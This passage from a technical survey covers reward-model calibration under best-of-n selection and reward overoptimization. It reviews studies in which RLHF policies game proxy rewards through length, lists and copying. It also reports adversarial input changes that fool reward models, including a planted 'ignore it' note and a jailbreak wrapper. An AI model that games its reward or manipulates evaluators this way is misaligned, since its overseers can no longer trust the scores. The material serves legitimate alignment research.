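where $h^2$ is the share of the variation in measured quality that is real, $\sigma$ is the spread of the measurements, and $\kappa_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If half the variation is noise and the spread is 1, the overstatement is about 0.3 for two candidates and 1.0 for 32. Without noise it disappears.

Zhuang and colleagues prove a more general version of the constructed example. Let $\theta$ be how easy a question is. The accuracy of winners with score $s$ is an average over questions, in which each level of easiness has a weight proportional to

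$$h(\theta)\, f(s \mid \theta)\, F(s \mid \theta)^{\,n-1}$$

Here $h$ describes how common that level is, $f$ describes how often answers at that level score $s$, and $F$ is the probability that another candidate scores at most $s$. Each extra candidate multiplies the weight by $F$. Candidates score lower on hard questions, so $F$ is larger there, and adding candidates shifts the average towards hard questions.

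The proof assumes that answers with the same score are right more often on easier questions. To check this, the team estimated how easy each question was from the average score of its competing answers. Answers scoring 0.8 to 0.9 were right 75.6% of the time in the hardest third of this scale, 93.4% in the middle third and 98.3% in the easiest. These results are consistent with the assumption but don't prove it.

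With 16 candidates, the selected answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 combinations of a generator and a verifier after ordinary calibration on single answers. The gap grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs. The proof does not depend on how attention works, so encoders that score answers should also be affected, but the tests covered only decision models and chat models.

### Correcting for selection

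The remedy is to calibrate on the answers the system returns. The developer runs the whole selection procedure on labeled questions and fits a small logistic model to predict whether the selected answer is right. The model's inputs are the selected answer's stated confidence, the average score of all the candidates, the number of candidates $n$, and log $n$. Isotonic calibration then adjusts the predictions with a curve that never decreases. The correction changes the stated confidence but not the verifier's weights.

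In the constructed example, most of the correction comes from the average score. With 32 candidates, about 26 score 80% on an easy question and about 6 do on a hard one. The corrected model can distinguish these cases and output about 95% for the easy question and 20% for the hard one, which is far more useful than 58% for both.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the approach in 184 settings. Besides best-of-n, these included systems that reason only when their confidence is low, like AutoThink, and cascades that pass low-confidence questions to a larger model. These systems also select, because the questions they pass on are not typical. For them, the correction groups answers by the confidence used to route the question.

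With ordinary calibration, stated confidence ranged from 11.7 points below accuracy to 20.5 points above it. The correction narrowed this range to between 2.7 points below and 2.1 points above. When the team fitted the correction on held-out examples and applied it to new datasets, confidence still exceeded accuracy by up to 6.1 points.

Acceptance thresholds also need to be set on selected answers. With 16 candidates and a target of at most 5% errors among automatically accepted answers, thresholds set on single answers missed the target in 44 of 67 combinations, while thresholds set on selected answers met it in all 67. For the StartLux models with 32 candidates, setting thresholds on selected answers reduced error rates from 7.6–10.1% to about 4%.

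Calibrating on selected answers can make the system accept very few of them. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) independently found the same problem in verifiers of step-by-step reasoning. For one of them, a small classifier attached to Qwen3-4B, the error among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the permitted level as the number of candidates grew. Calibrating on selected answers restored the guarantee, but with 32 candidates the share of accepted answers fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four main tests. The calibration sets had only 74 and 122 problems, and larger ones might allow a less cautious threshold.

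Even without best-of-n, good calibration doesn't ensure that a developer can accept many of a model's answers. On the held-out data, the 4B AutoThink model's calibration error was only 3.7 points, but at a 5% error limit a developer could accept just 2% of its answers, compared with about half for the 9B and 27B models. Too many of the 4B model's most confident single-pass answers were wrong. Accepting only answers that it had reasoned about raised the share to 23%.

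## Overoptimization experiments: reward hacking in T5 and decoder-only reward models

Recalibrating after selection can correct a reward model's confidence, but it doesn't improve the selected response. With enough candidates or training, the true quality of the responses can stop rising and then fall while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this form of reward hacking overoptimization. The main experiments on it used decoders and T5, an encoder-decoder, and give some indication of whether an encoder would be easier or harder to exploit.

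### A large reward model in place of human judges

Collecting enough human ratings to measure overoptimization would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score of its responses. All the models were GPT-3-style decoders.

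The results depend on how far optimization has moved the policy. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the initial one:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is 0 if the policy hasn't changed. If every response the policy now produces is eight times as likely as it was under the initial policy, the KL divergence is log 8, or about 2.1. Gao and colleagues use the square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, because KL behaves like a squared distance.

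For best-of-n, KL follows from n alone. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's possible responses that score below the selected one. For a single random response, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.8 for the best of 16, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. The formula is exact only if responses never tie. If a policy has two equally likely responses, the best of 16 is nearly always the better one, and KL is only log 2, or 0.7. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the formula as an upper bound.

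### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe the gold score, measured from the initial policy's average:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains erode. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

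The team chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small changes.

PPO moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. They looked more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score, where PPO reached a higher peak.

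Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and smaller values of $\beta$, and both changed roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. More preference data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, but four times as much new data made a clear difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started from better responses, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

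Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy causes part of the shortfall through the optimizer's curse. But if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, expected quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold curve eventually falls.

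Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are usually better in that data, the proxy can learn that longer is always better, and optimization then produces answers that are far too long. On this account, $\beta$ measures how badly the proxy generalizes to unfamiliar responses, and a larger proxy generalizes better.

### A test with current models

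The 2022 experiment's findings about particular model sizes are now mainly of historical interest. Its gold model is smaller than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 models, and its proxies come from a model family that was superseded long ago. The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, so any mistake they had in common counted as correct.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They wanted to know how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, which Gao and colleagues had not reduced to a formula. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain is at most

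$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above average. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%.

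To test this, the team trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 80.3% for one in $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ fit almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiment selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy, and all its proxies were decoders, as in 2022.

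### How T5 produces a score

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes a reward model for judging summaries, built on T5-XXL with 13 billion parameters. The encoder receives the original text and the summary, each with a prefix that identifies it. The decoder receives only fixed scoring tokens and outputs a single number. The model is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, as a scalar decoder is.

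The scoring tokens attend to the text through cross-attention. Their role is similar to that of the end-of-sequence token in a standard decoder-only reward model, except that the text representations they use are computed with bidirectional attention.

Gooding and Mansoor trained each of their models on 2,000 comparisons, and the best reached a rank correlation of 0.76 with expert ratings of fluency. So the threshold of 2,000 comparisons in the GPT-3 experiments is not a general minimum.

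### Ensembles of T5 reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that if one scores a bad response too highly, the others won't. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much this depends on whether the models share a pretraining run. At each of three sizes, they pretrained T5 five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

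Combining Bradley-Terry models requires some care because each model can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt. Suppose one model scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them 0 and 1. An ensemble that takes the lower score for each response always follows the second model, merely because its overall level is lower. To prevent this, the team added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero:

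$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + \eta\,(r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}})^2, \qquad \eta = 0.01$$

The 25 models were about equally accurate on data like their training data. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Their scores differed more once they were used for optimization. When one of these models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above the average summary. The gain was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining.

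The preference data evidently leaves open how to score unusual responses, and the features learned in pretraining help settle it. Two models fine-tuned from the same weights are therefore likely to make the same mistakes. The effect on an ensemble is easy to calculate. If each of $m$ members has an error variance of $s^2$ and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

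$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With five members, averaging removes 40% of the variance if $\rho$ is 0.5 but only 16% if $\rho$ is 0.8.

The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the selected response higher than one from the original policy. Each ensemble averages five members. The selected response is the best of 64 for summaries and the best of 32 for dialogue.

| Task | Size of each model | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
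|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220M | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries | 770M | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries | 3B | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue | 220M | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue | 770M | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue | 3B | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Ensembles whose members have different pretraining seeds do best in every row. But a single larger model is often a better use of the same compute. One 770-million-parameter model beats an ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models on both tasks, even though the ensemble has 1.1 billion parameters in total. Small encoders would reduce the compute an ensemble needs, but these results suggest that a developer should try a larger model first.

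Later projects have looked for ensembles that need fewer computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists some designs in which several linear heads share one network and others in which each member has its own LoRA adapter. All of these use a single set of pretrained weights, so they lack the source of variety that helped T5 most.

### Errors that every member shared

Even the best ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with PPO and found that, in dialogue, the share of answers containing a list rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. In a separate task that rewarded only factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an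 easy way to avoid mistakes.

Averaging can't remove an error that all members make, since the formula gives no reduction when $\rho$ is 1. The members had different seeds but shared an architecture, a pretraining corpus and preference pairs. Members would differ more in an ensemble that combined an encoder with a decoder, and it would be worth testing whether that ensemble also rewarded lists and length.

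Results under PPO differed greatly between model sizes. The next table shows the average reward the larger T5 assigns to the summaries as the KL penalty gets weaker. Each ensemble averages five models pretrained with different seeds.

| KL penalty | 220M, single | 220M, ensemble | 3B, single | 3B, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.37 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
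| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 | 1.73 | 2.37 |

With the 3-billion-parameter models, the outside reward keeps rising as the penalty on the policy weakens. With the smallest models, it soon peaks and then declines, and the policy trained with a single reward model scores lower at the weakest penalty than at the strongest. The ensemble delays and reduces this decline but doesn't prevent it. It would be hard to predict such different outcomes from the difference in accuracy on familiar pairs, 65.8% against 71.4%.

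The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it may have missed errors it shared with them. Ensembles also helped when a separate language model with no access to that data did the evaluation, but this evaluation showed more reward hacking in the PPO runs of even the largest models.

### Changes to the input that shouldn't matter

Reward models can also fail when no policy is being optimized against them. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of change to RewardBench items, none of which should affect which response is better. Some changes are mild, such as typing errors or paraphrases, while others are deliberately misleading.

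The team tested seven scalar and three generative reward models, all built on decoders. The generative models took both responses as input at once and output their preference as the probability of a token. The table compares the accuracy of three Skywork models based on Llama 3.1 before and after each change.

| Change | Scalar, 8B | Generative, 8B | Generative, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap neighboring letters in half the words | 91 → 84 | 89 → 84 | 92 → 88 |
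| Put the better response before the prompt, with a note to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 92 → 79 | 95 → 81 |
| Write the prompt in a simple letter cipher | 91 → 66 | 92 → 77 | 95 → 86 |
| Exchange the answer formats of right and wrong math solutions | 95 → 73 | 95 → 80 | 97 → 83 |
| Label each correct line of code "bad" and each wrong line "good" | 93 → 22 | 97 → 21 | 99 → 42 |
| Add the other response's code after each program | 93 → 15 | 97 → 62 | 99 → 49 |

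Paraphrasing lowered the scalar model's accuracy from 91% to 75% and the 70B generative model's from 92% to 82%. Neither type was consistently more robust. When the team wrapped harmful requests in a well-known jailbreak prompt, another 70B generative model, Self-taught evaluator, chose the refusal 8% of the time, down from 91%. The 70B model in the table lost 3 percentage points on the same prompt.

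The answer-format result supports the earlier suspicion that RewardBench's math items contain cues that reveal which solution is correct. The correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. TinyRM's 91.2% on reasoning includes these items, and nobody has reported its score with the formats swapped.

Adding the other program's code comes closest to testing whether a decoder overweights the end of a text. The original program returns before the added code can run, so its behavior doesn't change. Three scalar models built on Llama 3.1 8B chose the version that ended with the correct code in 79% to 87% of cases, but three others chose it in only 50% to 53%, though they also have a causal mask. One-way attention evidently doesn't always cause this bias. Running the same test on an encoder would show whether two-way attention reduces it.

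### Training with paraphrases

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each training response $y$ as $\tilde y$, and then penalized any difference between the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + 10\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating. The table gives accuracy on the original items and the average after the changes.

| RewardBench section | Standard, original | Standard, changed | With penalty, original | With penalty, changed |
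|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty roughly halves the drop in accuracy in both chat sections, and it helps against many changes that have little to do with paraphrasing. However, part of the improvement comes from the new model being less accurate on the original items. This accounts for 3.1 of the 7.4 points by which the drop shrinks in ordinary chat. On safety, the new model is less accurate on both the original and the changed items.

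A language-model judge favored the more robust reward model's results in up to 59% of comparisons when each model picked the best of 64 responses or selected data for further training. The more robust model was still favored in 52% to 58% of comparisons when the two responses were almost equal in length. The method does not depend on the attention mask, so it should be just as easy to apply to an encoder.

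### Whether two-way attention resists superficial cues

One argument for encoders is that two-way attention should make them harder to exploit, because the vectors for a confident opening can reflect the nonsense that follows.

The T5 results are strong evidence against the strongest version of this argument. T5 reward models process the whole response with two-way attention, yet they still favored lists, length and copying. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa also scored far below chance on difficult chat, where the worse response often looks better. Cues such as length are just as available with two-way attention, and a model will use them if they help it fit the training pairs.

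Two-way attention might still reduce some kinds of hacking. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes three patterns in policies trained with PPO: incoherent strings of impressive terms, excessive length, and answers that stay on topic but miss the user's request. An encoder might be better at detecting incoherent text, because learning to recover hidden words from the context on both sides requires knowing which words fit together. But next-token prediction teaches much the same thing, and the T5 experiments include no comparable model with causal attention to show whether one-way attention would have done worse.

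Results from other systems don't establish whether architecture affects reward hacking. Policies trained with ESFP-RM through reinforcement learning did well, but the reward model also used written explanations. Interaction distillation improved a decoder's rewards, but much of the gain depended on what the encoder teacher had learned from inference data.

### Whether small encoders are easier to exploit

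The opposite argument is that encoders are easy to exploit because they are small and have learned less about the world. The claim about size is well supported for small models in general. In the GPT-3 experiments, quality fell faster with smaller proxies, and with the smallest T5 it collapsed. The larger TinyRM has 400 million parameters, which puts it between the two smaller T5 sizes, so a developer should expect a policy to exploit it if trained against it for long.

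The GPT-3 proxies were decoders and followed the same pattern, so none of this is specific to encoders. Skywork's smallest decoder showed that size matters less for accuracy when the preference data is good. It is less clear whether good data protects a small reward model equally well against strong optimization by a policy.

Gao and colleagues suggested that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs might be equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and they found weak evidence for this. If this also held across architectures, a developer could compare the robustness of an encoder and a decoder by their loss on held-out pairs. The T5 models are a reason for caution, since models with nearly equal accuracy disagreed once optimization began.

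In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models gave better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained the policies to give relevant, factual and complete answers, using reward models based on Longformer, an encoder for long texts. The result fits the evidence that a reward model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to how well it works in reinforcement learning. It also shows that encoders can supply usable rewards, though not how decoders would have done in their place.

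### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have optimized the same policy against encoder and decoder reward models matched in size, pretraining text and preference pairs. The evidence so far suggests that small model size and poor preference data are more likely causes of reward hacking than whether attention is bidirectional or causal.

Such an experiment wouldn't require training a policy. A large gold model could label the pairs, and the matched Ettin encoders and decoders could serve as proxies. The policy would generate several thousand responses to each prompt, and every proxy would choose among the same responses. If the encoder's $\beta$ were lower than the decoder's at each size, encoders would have a real advantage. Similar curves at equal size would mean that small encoders are exploitable only because they are small. Adding Ettin's converted models would help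 separate the effect of the attention mask from that of pretraining.
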